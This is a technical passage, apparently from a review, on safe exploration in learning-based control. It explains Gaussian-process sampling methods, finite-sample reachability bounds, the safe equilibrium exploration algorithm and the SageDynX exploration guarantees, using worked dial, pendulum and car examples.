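Another solution is to draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and keep each one fixed for the whole plan. The planner simulates the same actions under every sampled function and accepts the plan only if all the simulated paths stay within the limits. In the example, every sampled value of a would bring the machine back to 0.

A computer can't store a random function with infinitely many values, but it needs the values only at the states that the simulation visits. Hewing and colleagues describe how to generate them one at a time. The computer draws a value at the starting state, adds it to the data as if it were a measurement, and moves to the next state. It then draws the next value from the updated Gaussian process. Every new value is consistent with the earlier ones, so the path is the same as if the computer had drawn the whole function in advance.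 The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also identifies long plans as the main difficulty for this approach.

In 2024, Prajapat and colleagues built this sampling into the optimisation and discarded any sample that left the error band. For a simulated pendulum, they compared three predictions of the range of possible states over 31 steps, using about 200,000 sampled functions as a reference. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues greatly overestimated the range, while a common method that treats the steps as independent and random greatly underestimated it. The region spanned by 20 sampled functions was close to the reference.

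The same controller steered a simulated car past other vehicles without a collision, planning 16 steps ahead with 20 samples. A planning step with one round of optimisation took about 32 milliseconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card. The test used two rounds, which took 64 milliseconds, slightly longer than the car's 60-millisecond control interval.

Twenty samples cannot guarantee safety, because the true function may lie between or beyond them. Prajapat and colleagues proved only that the samples cover the true behaviour as their number goes to infinity.

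### How many samples are enough

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, replaced this limit with a finite number. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of N sampled functions lies within ε of the true function at every input if

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε))).

The quantity φ(ε) measures how rarely a random function stays close to a given one. Before any data are observed, a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ε of zero everywhere with probability e^−φ(ε). The constant C, which is calculated from the norm bound and the data, allows for the distance between the estimate and the true function.

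The proof shows that each sample is close to the true function with probability at least p = e^−(C + φ(ε)). The chance that none of the N samples is close is then at most (1 − p)^N, and the formula keeps that chance to at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the risk that C is too small. For a total risk of 1 percent, the formula gives the following numbers.

| C + φ(ε) | Chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
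|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 784 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 117,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 17 million |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 2.6 billion |

The required number of samples can be very large because a sample must be close to the true function everywhere at once, which becomes much less likely as the tolerance ε shrinks. The number grows exponentially with φ(ε). For the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, φ(ε) grows at most in proportion to (ln(1/ε))^(1+d). With two inputs, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the logarithm and multiplies this bound by eight. For Matérn kernels, which describe rougher functions, the required number grows faster.

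A cautious norm bound also increases the number of samples needed, because C contains B²/2. In the version of the theorem for bounded noise, raising B from 3 to 6 adds 13.5 to C and multiplies that number by about 730,000.

The theorem assumes that the true dynamics satisfy the norm bound, not that they are a random draw from the Gaussian process. Functions sampled from the process do not satisfy the bound, because with probability one they are too rough to lie in the RKHS. The proof still works because it needs a sample that is close to the true function, and such a sample can be less smooth than that function.

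Since the closest sample can be wrong by ε, the planner surrounds every simulated path with a ball. If the unknown function acts directly on the state, the radius after k steps is

(ε + w̄) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)),

where w̄ is the noise bound and L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. This is step-by-step propagation again, but it applies only to the tolerance and the noise instead of the full width of the error band.

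### Removing samples that new data contradict

A predictive controller's optimisation problem must still have a solution after each new measurement, a property called recursive feasibility. Engineers usually prove it by showing that the rest of the old plan still works. Sampled functions complicate the proof because each function's simulation restarts from the measured state, even if that function could not have produced that state.

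This example uses the same machine with five samples, a = 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The true value is 0.97, within 0.05 of a sample, and the noise is at most 0.02. The final state must now lie within 0.15 of zero. Under the plan of +1 followed by −1, the predicted final state is 0 for all five samples.

After the action +1, the controller measures a state of 0.98. If all five samples restart from there, the sample with a = 0.8 predicts a final state of 0.18 and the one with a = 1.2 predicts −0.22. Both predictions lie outside the limit, so the old plan no longer satisfies it, and there may be no other plan that does. But neither sample could have produced the measured state, because they predicted 0.8 and 1.2 for that step.

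The controller of Prajapat and colleagues removes such samples. In the example, the prediction of a sample within 0.05 of the truth can differ from the measured state by at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Only the sample with a = 1.0 passes this test, and it predicts a final state of −0.02. For longer plans, the controller compares each sample's old prediction with its new one at every future step. It removes the sample if the two differ by more than a threshold cᵢ at any step i. The threshold depends on ε, the noise bound and the Lipschitz constant, and is large enough that the sample close to the truth always passes.

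The same thresholds serve as safety margins. In each plan, the predicted state i steps ahead must be inside the limits by at least c₀ + c₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁. One step later, that state is only i − 1 steps ahead, so its required margin is smaller by cᵢ₋₁. The remaining samples' predictions have moved by no more than cᵢ₋₁, so the rest of the old plan still meets the required margins. The plan must also end in a region where a fixed action keeps the machine safe under every sample. Prajapat and colleagues prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step with probability at least 1 − δ.

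The controller draws all the samples in its finite model set before it starts and doesn't update the Gaussian process while running, so new measurements can only remove wrong candidates from the set.

### Car and pendulum experiments

In their 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues tested the predicted regions on a simulated car that swerves into another lane. The car's movement depends on its heading and steering angle through three unknown functions, which the Gaussian processes learned from 45 exact measurements. For a given sequence of 51 actions, about three seconds of driving, they used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples to compute regions that contain the car with a probability of at least 99 percent. More samples gave a smaller tolerance and a tighter region, and with enough samples the region stayed within the track. The benefit levelled off as the number of samples grew.

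For the same actions, Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids became extremely large within 14 steps and were soon too large to compute. The balls around the sampled paths grew far more slowly, because feedback and a suitably weighted distance reduced the Lipschitz constant to 1.0016. At that value, an error repeated at every step adds up to about 53 times its size after 51 steps. But the car test did not involve planning, so no controller had to optimise its actions over 20 million samples.

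The pendulum test did include planning, with a controller that had to bring a simulated pendulum to rest upright without exceeding a speed limit. With 36 earlier measurements, a tolerance of 0.002 and a required probability of 99.9 percent, the theorem gives a sample count of only 70. This implies that each sample had about a 9 percent chance of being close to the true function everywhere. For the car, with 20 million samples, the chance is roughly one in four million. One reason for the difference is that a sample must match only one unknown function for the pendulum but three at once for the car.

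The controller stabilised the pendulum within all its limits, but each round of optimisation took about 105 milliseconds, and the pendulum needed a new action every 15 milliseconds. The 99.9 percent figure also depends on φ(ε), which Prajapat and colleagues approximated by counting how many random samples stayed close to the estimate.

### A planning model with a limited slope

Some learners plan with a single function from the model set instead of many samples. The estimate μ, the obvious choice, partly follows the noise in the data, so its norm can exceed B, and there may be no Lipschitz constant that holds for the estimates at all stages of learning. Iten and colleagues need such a constant for their proofs, because the possible error in a predicted trajectory grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant times the length of the plan.

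Their solution is to plan with the function closest to the estimate that satisfies the norm bound. Suppose B = 1 and the only measurement is a reading of 1.05, with λ = 0.05 as before. The estimate is a bump of height 1.047, so its norm is also 1.047. The closest permitted function is the same bump with a height of 1. With more data, the computer searches for the weights α of a sum of kernels, one for each measurement. If α_N are the weights of the estimate, it minimises

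(α − α_N)ᵀ K (I + K/λ²) (α − α_N), subject to αᵀ K α ≤ B².

Iten and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution and that the solution differs from the estimate by at most 2βσ at any input. The solution may therefore lie outside the original band of ±βσ, but it is never more than 3βσ from the true dynamics. Its Lipschitz constant depends only on B and the kernel, not on how much data the learner collects.

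The fix matters mainly for the theory, since Iten and colleagues report that planning with the estimate works well in practice. Their learner optimizes for reward and information and does not guarantee safety during learning. A safe controller could use the norm-bounded function for its best prediction but would still have to check its plans against the rest of the model set.

### Error bands for large data sets

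Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, as the comparison with SafeOpt showed. Faster approximations exist, but they lacked an error band valid at all inputs at once. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, August 2026) derives one. The method replaces the kernel with a sum of M sines and cosines whose frequencies lie on a fixed grid. The fitting time then grows with the cube of M instead of the cube of the number of measurements. With 500 sines and cosines and 10,000 measurements, that would reduce the computation by a factor of roughly 8,000.

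The new band has the form

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ e + βσ(z),

where e is the largest part of the true function that the chosen sines and cosines can't represent. The factor β also contains an extra term for this error. Each frequency has a weight, which falls as the frequency rises, and the error e is at most 2B times the square root of the sum of all the discarded weights. The engineer can therefore choose a target for e and keep as many frequencies as it requires.

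Jagdt and colleagues used the band in SafeMPC to explore a simulated pendulum. They set a norm bound of 20 for each of the two state variables and targets for e of 0.000005 and 0.0000005. Over 50 runs for each size of initial data set, the controller gathered about as much information as one with a full Gaussian process. Its computing time hardly changed as the initial data set grew, while the controller with the full Gaussian process took longer. Each variable's band had a confidence level of 95 percent, so both bands hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

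Unlike Koller and colleagues, they used the theoretical β, which was above 20 here because it includes the norm bound. The task was easy enough for such a large factor because the noise was tiny and the rough model had almost the correct mass, 0.149 instead of 0.150 kilograms. The plans in these runs were only four steps long, and SafeMPC still computed its ellipsoids step by step. The new band makes the calculation faster for large data sets, but the planner still guards against dynamics that change during a plan.

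## How a smaller model set enlarges the safe zone

Ruling out a model can make more actions safe, and the learner can then take measurements at those actions that may rule out more models. The machine with the dial is a simple example. As before, the response must not exceed 1.8, readings can be off by up to 0.05, and the last reading was 0.5 at setting 1. Suppose the true response is half the setting, which the engineer doesn't know, and the readings happen to be exact. With L = 1.2, the engineer can safely go up to setting 2.04. The reading there is 1.02, which rules out every function above 1.07 at that point, so the next test can go up to 2.64. The table gives the highest safe setting for each test, rounded down.

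| Test | L = 1.2 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.90 |

The steps get shorter as the readings approach the limit. With the larger L, the first steps are shorter, and the engineer needs more tests to get as far. Both columns approach 3.5, where the reading plus its possible error reaches 1.8. The settings between 3.5 and 3.6 are also safe, but the engineer can't prove it from these readings.

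In a machine with dynamics, an action must also lead to a state from which the machine can stay within its limits. Suppose an exact measurement shows that a tested state-action pair leads to a state inside the safe zone, at a distance m from the zone's edge. Then any pair within m/L of the tested one also leads into the zone, and we can add that pair to the zone if its own state is within the limits.

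### Growing a region of attraction

Berkenkamp and colleagues build this loop around a Lyapunov function v, which gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If a policy lowers v from every state with v ≤ c, the machine never leaves that set, called a region of attraction, and eventually settles at the target. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good choice for v.

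The Gaussian process predicts the next state only to within an error band, so the learner checks the highest value that v could take in that band. Suppose that, away from the target, v is the distance to it. From state 1, the model predicts a next state of 0.7, give or take 0.4. The distance could grow from 1 to 1.1, so state 1 fails the check. If more data shrink the error to 0.2, the distance can be at most 0.9, and state 1 passes.

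A computer can check only a finite grid of states, so it demands an extra margin to cover the states in between. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the condition is

highest possible v(next state) < v(x) − (L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v) · τ,

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the function v, the dynamics and the policy. If all three equal 1 and τ is 0.02, the margin is 0.06, and state 1 still passes because 0.9 is less than 0.94.

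The learner then repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy that gives the largest c for which every grid state with v ≤ c passes the check.
2. List all state-action pairs in this region whose next state is certain to have v ≤ c. These actions can differ from the policy's, because the policy can bring the machine back afterwards.
3. Test the pair on the list for which the value of v at the next state is most uncertain.
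4. Update the model and start again.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never leaves the true region of attraction. After finitely many tests, the learner has identified a safe set at least as large as that of a competitor that can test anywhere in its own safe set and measure v at the next state to a chosen accuracy.

However, the region always has the shape of the bowl, so a single failing state on one side limits c and therefore the region on every side. Finding the best policy in step 1 is also intractable, so the practical version trains a neural network by gradient descent and loses the guarantee on exploration.

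In a simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues used this version to balance a pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the region of attraction had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. Like Koller and colleagues, they set β to 2 instead of its theoretical value, so the proof doesn't strictly cover this test.

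Later methods rely on the same link between data and stability. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes how a safe set based on a Lyapunov function expands as the Gaussian process becomes more certain. Prajapat and colleagues suggest computing one Lyapunov function for many sampled models to find a region where every plan can safely end. This region can also grow as the model set shrinks.

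### Finding the next safe test with a linear program

If the dynamics are linear, a learner can compute exactly which starting states are safe to test. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) considers a system x(t+1) = A x(t) with n state variables and an unknown matrix A. The learner chooses a starting state, observes one step, then restarts from another state. A starting state x is safe if x and Ax stay within the limits for every matrix A in the model set. Each starting state has a cost, and the learner looks for the safe one with the lowest cost.

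The model set contains infinitely many matrices, so the computer can't check them one by one. But if linear inequalities describe both the safety limits and the model set, finding the worst matrix for each limit is a linear program. Every linear program that maximises one quantity has a dual, which minimises another and reaches the same value. Replacing each search for the worst matrix with its dual turns the whole problem into one linear program, whose solution is the next starting point.

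Exact measurements from n linearly independent starting states determine A. If the safe starting state with the lowest objective value is a linear combination of earlier ones, the algorithm mixes in a small share of another safe state that adds information. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, no method can safely identify A. Otherwise, n measurements are enough.

One example shows why the learner must update its model set between tests. Two state variables must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. At first only the start (1, 1) is safe, since the largest possible entries take both variables to 2 + 1 = 3, the upper limit. The true matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the measured next state is (1, 2). The entries in the first row must therefore add up to 1, which is possible only for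 (1, 0). The entries in the second row must add up to 2, so that row could be anything from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

With this smaller model set, the safe starts form a region with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1.5). A test at (2, 1) gives the next state (2, 3), which is possible only if the second row of A is (1, 1). A is now known, and the safe region grows to the full triangle with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A learner that had to choose all its tests in advance could have tested only (1, 1) and would never have identified A.

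Updating the model set also lowers the total cost of learning. In 100 random systems with four state variables, the average cost was −1.22 with updates and −0.77 with tests fixed in advance. A lower bound computed as if the true matrix were known was −3.18.

These results guarantee safety for one step after each start. Ahmadi and colleagues extend them to bounded noise, and also compute the safe starts exactly for two steps if the model set is an ellipsoid. For an unlimited number of steps, deciding whether a single start is safe is NP-hard even when A is known, so no known method solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. For this case, they compute a smaller region that is certainly safe.

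### Candidate transitions as a graph

Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, requires a Lipschitz constant L and an initial model set, but no Lyapunov function or formula for the dynamics. Its practical version also requires a finite grid of states and actions. The learner can start the machine in any state, so it can measure every state-action pair in the current safe zone. One measurement of each pair is enough because the dynamics are free of noise.

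The algorithm represents the model set as a graph. Each vertex (x, u, x′) stands for one candidate transition, from state x under action u to the next state x′. An edge connects two vertices that belong to different state-action pairs if

‖x₁′ − x₂′‖ ≤ L · ‖(x₁, u₁) − (x₂, u₂)‖,

which means that the same function could contain both transitions. If the grid has N state-action pairs, a complete candidate for the dynamics picks one vertex for each pair. It respects the bound L exactly when edges connect all N chosen vertices to one another. Such a fully connected group is an N-clique. Computer scientists use the same picture for other puzzles in which every variable has a list of possible values. In *On Minimal Constraint Networks* (2011), for example, the cliques that include every variable are the solutions.

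The learner removes a vertex if a measurement of its state-action pair gave a different next state. It also removes a vertex that belongs to no N-clique, because no function in the model set can contain that transition and respect L. Once no more vertices meet either condition, the remaining vertices give the smallest model set that the data and L justify.

### Finding the largest safe zone

For a given model set, Yang and colleagues compute the largest safe zone by assigning each state-action pair a danger value G. If the machine could break a limit after k steps at the earliest, despite the best possible later actions, then G = γᵏ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a possible violation after three steps gives G = 0.73. If no violation is possible, G is zero. The values satisfy an equation similar to the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning:

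G(x, u) = 1 if x breaks a limit, and otherwise

G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ · min over u′ of G(x′, u′),

where x′ ranges over the transition set of (x, u) and u′ over all actions. The maximum assumes the worst next state, and the minimum assumes the best response to it.

The computer starts with any values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to the only solution. If they start at zero, the first round marks the states that break a limit by giving them nonzero values, the second marks the pairs that could lead there in one step, and so on. On a finite grid, the rounds eventually stop marking new pairs, and those that still have G = 0 form the largest safe zone. New pairs can also join the zone as a group, each safe only because it leads to the others.

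### The neighbour test and what it misses

Searching for N-cliques can take far too long, so SEE uses a quicker test. It removes a vertex if some other state-action pair has no candidate next state that shares an edge with it. Every N-clique includes one vertex from each state-action pair, so a vertex that fails this test can't belong to one. Removing a vertex may cause others to fail, so the algorithm repeats the test until it finds no more vertices to remove.

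Once the learner has measured a pair, only one next state remains possible for it, and the test amounts to the Lipschitz envelope described earlier. The test can also use pairs that the learner has never measured, if the initial model already limits their possible next states.

The test can keep transitions that no function in the model set contains. Suppose three state-action pairs are equally far apart, and L allows any two of their next states to differ by at most 2.

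| Pair | Candidate next states |
|---|---|
| A | −3, 0, 3 |
| B | −4, 2 |
| C | −2, 4 |

The next state 0 for pair A is compatible with 2 for B and with −2 for C, so it passes the neighbour test. But 2 and −2 are 4 apart and can't occur together. The only complete choices for A, B and C are −3, −4, −2 and 3, 2, 4, so 0 is impossible for A. The test doesn't rule out 0 because it doesn't check whether the neighbours are compatible with each other.

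This test is a form of arc consistency, which computer scientists have long used to solve constraint puzzles. *Layered Fixed Point Logic* (2012) credits the standard algorithm for it, AC-3, to Alan Mackworth in 1977. With at most M candidates for each pair, the version in SEE takes up to about N³M³ steps. One of the test systems has N = 6,355 and M = 13, so its worst case is about 560 trillion steps. AC-3 rechecks only the pairs that a removal might affect, which reduces the worst case to N²M³, or about 89 billion steps.

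### How hard the exact test is

Yang and colleagues justify the shortcut by comparing the exact test to the clique decision problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. They argue that classifying every vertex correctly would also show whether the graph has a clique of size N.

That argument has two gaps. The clique problem is hard for arbitrary graphs, but the edges in SEE come from distances, and the problem could be easier on such graphs. Also, if the model set is calibrated and L is large enough, the true dynamics always form an N-clique, so the learner doesn't have to check whether one exists and only has to determine which vertices belong to one.

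The neighbour test is exact when the state is a single number and the transition sets have no gaps. Once the test has finished, taking the lowest remaining next state for every pair gives a function that respects L, and so does taking the highest. Weighted averages of these two functions, rounded down to the grid, reach every value in between. *Algorithmic aspects of M-Lipschitz mappings of graphs* (2018) proves a related result for networks in which each node holds a whole number and neighbours may differ by at most M. When some of the numbers are fixed, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether the rest can be filled in.

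Hard cases appear when the state has several variables. Suppose every next state is a corner of a square, and L allows certain state-action pairs to lead to the same corner or adjacent corners, but not opposite ones. Finding a consistent choice is then a list homomorphism problem. According to *Fine-grained complexity of the graph homomorphism problem for bounded-treewidth graphs* (2019), such problems are NP-complete unless the permitted combinations match the overlaps of intervals on a line, which those for the square do not. *Computing list homomorphisms in geometric intersection graphs* (2022) reports that, even with connected transition sets, the problem is NP-complete unless every cycle of four or more vertices has a shortcut, which the square lacks.

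With enough action variables, the distances between state-action pairs can produce any pattern of such constraints. A third state variable allows an extra next state that always gives a consistent choice, so the problem is also hard for calibrated model sets. The exact test is therefore NP-hard in general, as Yang and colleagues say. But this construction needs about one action variable for every action on the grid, so it doesn't show that the test is hard for systems with few variables, such as those in their experiments.

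### Why the loop converges

SEE alternates between computing the largest safe zone and removing vertices from the model set. Because the algorithm never adds a vertex, the model set never grows. The safe zone never shrinks, since transitions from every pair in the old zone still lead back into it when the transition sets get smaller. On a finite grid, both must therefore stop changing after a finite number of rounds. Yang and colleagues call the result an equilibrium, meaning that the zone is the largest one that is safe under the model set, and the model set is the smallest one that can be justified by measurements in the zone.

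They also prove that the model set in each round depends only on the current zone and the initial model set, so the order in which the learner collected its data makes no difference. With the neighbour test, the model set still shrinks and the zone still grows, but the loop can stop before it reaches the exact equilibrium.

### Experiments on three small grids

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems, and no run broke a safety limit. One system, the double integrator, is a point with a position from −20 to 20 and a speed from −15 to 15. At each step, the position changes by the speed, and the speed changes by an action from −2 to 2. Position, speed and action are all integers, and leaving the grid of allowed positions and speeds counts as a violation. The system's true Lipschitz constant is √3, or about 1.73.

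At the start, each transition set contained all grid states within distance 2 of the true next state. The learner also had the exact dynamics of 39 state-action pairs near rest. The table gives the results for these defaults and for changes to one of them at a time.

| Setting | Value | Rounds | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | 1.73 (default) | 8 | 100% |
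| | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Radius of the initial transition sets | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| | 10 | 11 | 100% |
| Pairs known exactly at the start | 1 | 1 | 0.04% |
| | 15 | 2 | 0.44% |
| | 405 | 5 | 100% |

An L of 2.00 is only 15 percent too high, yet the learner found almost nothing. The grid probably explains much of this sudden drop. Two grid states can be 1, 1.41 or 2 apart, but nothing in between. If a measured pair is one grid step away, both L = 1.73 and L = 1.90 leave nine possible next states, while L = 2.00 leaves thirteen. In the dial example, a larger L only slowed the engineer down because the first steps could be shorter, but a learner on a grid can't take a step shorter than one cell.

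The learner also needed enough known pairs at the start. With 15 it stopped almost immediately, but with 39 it found the whole safe zone. But it did not need to know the dynamics everywhere. In the default run, each pair outside the true safe zone still had 5.6 wrong candidates on average when the learner finished.

On a pendulum with 3,087 state-action pairs, SEE found 52.05 percent of the true safe zone in 14 rounds. This test used separate Lipschitz constants for the state and the action as well as the overall L.

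| Change to the pendulum test | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|
| None | 52.05% |
| Exact dynamics known for more states | 62.71% |
| Exact dynamics known for fewer actions | 4.55% |
| Initial transition sets with radius 4 instead of 3 | 10.10% |
| L = 4 instead of 3 | 8.55% |
| Constant for the action 3 instead of 2 | 9.88% |
| Constant for the state 4 instead of 3 | 52.05% |

The pendulum result deserves some caution, because the equation in the paper doesn't match these constants. In that equation, one extra unit of torque changes the speed by 0.9 radians per second in one time step. That is 4.5 grid steps, but L = 3 allows only 3. The effect of the angle on the next speed is about 4.4 in physical units, which is also too large. Either the printed values contain a mistake, or L was too small and the safety proof doesn't cover this test.

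The third system was a unicycle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a rectangular obstacle on a grid with 35,805 state-action pairs. SEE started without exact knowledge of any pair and found 95.78 percent of the true safe zone in 10 rounds. The zone began at the far edge of the grid, where the unicycle had already passed the obstacle. It then grew backwards as the learner found earlier states that led safely into it.

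All three tests made learning easier than it would be on a real machine. There was no noise, so a single measurement was enough to determine where a pair leads. The initial transition sets were centred on the true next states, which an engineer would not know. Yang and colleagues suggest building the initial sets from plausible ranges for quantities such as mass and friction, or from a statistical model fitted to earlier data.

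### Why the final zone can fall short

A pair that is safe on the real machine can still stay outside the final zone if one remaining candidate model leads to danger and no safe measurement can rule that model out. Suppose the dial can turn only in whole steps. With L = 2, the response at setting 2 could be as high as 2.55, so the engineer never leaves setting 1, although settings 2 and 3 are also safe. More tests inside the zone wouldn't help, but a smaller valid L or a better initial model would.

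The true safe zone may also consist of separate parts. Exploration usually spreads outwards from the edge of the known zone, so Yang and colleagues expect it to reach only the part where it began. Exploring another part would require starting there.

The neighbour test can shrink the safe zone further by failing to rule out some impossible transitions. For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues don't know how much of the missing 48 percent the test caused and how much any safe learner would have missed with the same L and initial model.

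### Larger systems

Computation grows quickly as the grid gets finer. For a system with two state variables and one action, halving the grid spacing gives about eight times as many pairs and four times as many candidates for each. The worst-case computation, which scales as N³M³, then rises by a factor of about 33,000. Yang and colleagues propose replacing the grid tables with neural networks, but they have not tested this.

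Other methods already run the loop with neural networks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several networks on the same data and trust their predictions only where they largely agree. When the learner proposes an action, a predictive controller changes it only as much as needed to keep all predicted states within the limits and the trusted region, and to end the plan where a known controller can keep the machine safe. As data accumulate, the networks' predictions agree in more places and the trusted region grows.

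The guarantee is weaker than SEE's. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the trusted region never shrinks, whereas Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding property for their safe zone. Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that the networks' average prediction is correct wherever the networks agree, but networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. On standard test problems, a simplified version of their method was much safer than earlier filters based on neural networks, and the learner performed about as well as one without a filter.

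In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the full model set with a finite number of sampled models and require each policy to be safe under all of them. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots. Like the sampling methods described earlier, it avoids a grid, but its safety depends on how well the samples represent the true dynamics.

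## How fast a learner can explore while staying safe

In the dial example, the engineer needed more tests with L = 2 than with L = 1.2. A short calculation shows how much a loose bound slows exploration and when it stops exploration altogether.

### The price of a loose bound

The true response is again half the setting, and it must not exceed 1.8. Readings can be off by up to 0.05 but happen to be exact. The engineer now starts at setting 0. After a test at setting u, the response there could be as high as 0.5u + 0.05, which leaves 1.75 − 0.5u before the limit. The response can rise by at most L per unit, so the highest permitted next setting is

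u + (1.75 − 0.5u) / L.

The engineer cannot go past setting 3.5. When the setting is g below 3.5, the formula allows a step of 0.5g/L, so each test multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.5/L.

| L | Distance left after each test | Tests to cover 95% of the distance | Highest setting if the dial moves in steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 58% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 11 | 2.0 |
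| 5 | 90% | 29 | 0 |

The true slope is 0.5, so L = 0.5 is the tightest valid bound. With that bound, the learner needs only one test. For much larger values of L, it needs about 6L tests.

The last column shows a worse effect. A step of 0.5 could raise the response by 0.5L, and the engineer has only 0.5g to spare, so the step is safe only while g is at least L. When L = 5, even the full distance of 3.5 is less than L, so the engineer never leaves setting 0. The same effect nearly stopped safe equilibrium exploration on its grid.

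*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) suggests that engineers who don't know a function's norm bound can overestimate it, which keeps exploration safe but may slow it down. The dial shows that a large enough overestimate can also prevent exploration.

### Why exploration comes to an end

If the dial turns smoothly, the engineer gets ever closer to 3.5 but never reaches it. To guarantee that exploration finishes, the learner needs a tolerance at which it may stop. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for a robot with known dynamics and unknown obstacles. A Gaussian process estimates how safe each position is, and the robot takes measurements only where the estimate's error band is at least as wide as the tolerance, ε. The path there and back to a known safe area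 must be safe even if the true safety of each position is at the lower edge of the band. Exploration ends when the robot can't reach any position that meets these conditions.

Each measurement adds at least ε² to the sum of the squared band widths at the measured places. That sum can't exceed C · β² · γ_n. Here β is the number of standard deviations in the band, γ_n is the most information that any n measurements could give about the function, and C depends on the noise. After n measurements, therefore,

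n · ε² ≤ C · β² · γ_n.

For common kernels, β²γ_n grows more slowly than n because later measurements partly repeat the information in earlier ones. The left side eventually exceeds the right, so the robot can take only finitely many measurements under this rule. Halving the tolerance ε at least quadruples the maximum number of measurements.

The rule lets the learner measure at any place that is uncertain enough. Earlier methods had to measure at the most uncertain place, which is often impractical for a machine that has to travel there.

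### Learning without precise steering

A robot that doesn't know its own dynamics has a further problem, because it can't steer exactly to the place it wants to measure. SageDynX, the algorithm that Prajapat and colleagues introduced in September 2025, solves this by combining pessimistic and optimistic planning. Each exploration policy must meet two conditions:

- under every model in the set, the machine stays within its limits and ends in a known safe set;
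- under at least one model, it passes through a state-action pair where the error band is at least ε_d wide.

If the real machine stays close to that model's predicted path, it takes a measurement near the uncertain pair. If it strays, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the machine has collected data there. Either way, at least one measurement comes from a pair where the band is at least ε_c wide, for a smaller threshold ε_c. Each round therefore gains some of the limited information available, so the counting argument above applies again.

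With probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX keeps the machine safe at all times and finishes after a bounded number of rounds. Its final policy then earns a reward within a constant times ε of that earned by the best policy that stays at least ε from every limit and that safe exploration can reach. The machine learns during one continuous run, so nobody has to reset it to a starting point.

The guarantee requires the learner to already know the dynamics inside its initial safe set to within ε_c and to be able to move between any two states there. The tolerance ε can't be smaller than an amount proportional to the noise bound. Safety holds forever, but the reward guarantee covers only a plan of fixed length.

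### Why long plans are expensive

The difference between ε_d and ε_c allows for the machine's drift from the predicted path. For a plan of H steps, Prajapat and colleagues set

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (ε_c + w̄) · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(H−1)), with r = L + L_w.

Here w̄ is the noise bound, L is the Lipschitz constant of the machine under its policy, and L_w limits how quickly the width of the error band changes between neighbouring states. The table gives the ratio of ε_d to ε_c when L_w = 0.1 and there is no noise.

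| L | Plan of 10 steps | Plan of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 2,016 |

With L = 1.5, doubling the plan's length makes the ratio about 105 times larger. To reach the same ε_d, the learner must keep measuring until the band is 105 times narrower. The bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ε_c², so it rises more than 10,000-fold. A similar sum appears in the step from ε_d to the final tolerance ε.

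These figures are for the worst case, and engineers can often improve them. The constant L applies to the machine and its feedback together, and the feedback helped lower L to 1.0016 in the earlier lane-change test.

### Upper and lower bounds on the number of tests

For the squared-exponential kernel and n state variables, SageDynX needs at most on the order of

(1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(2n)

measurements, apart from constants and logarithmic factors that don't depend on n. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least on the order of

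(λ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(n/2),

where λ measures the size of the noise and B is the norm bound. With two state variables and B = 1, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the upper bound by 1,600 and the lower bound by 200. For the rougher functions that Matérn kernels describe, the gap between the two bounds is wider.

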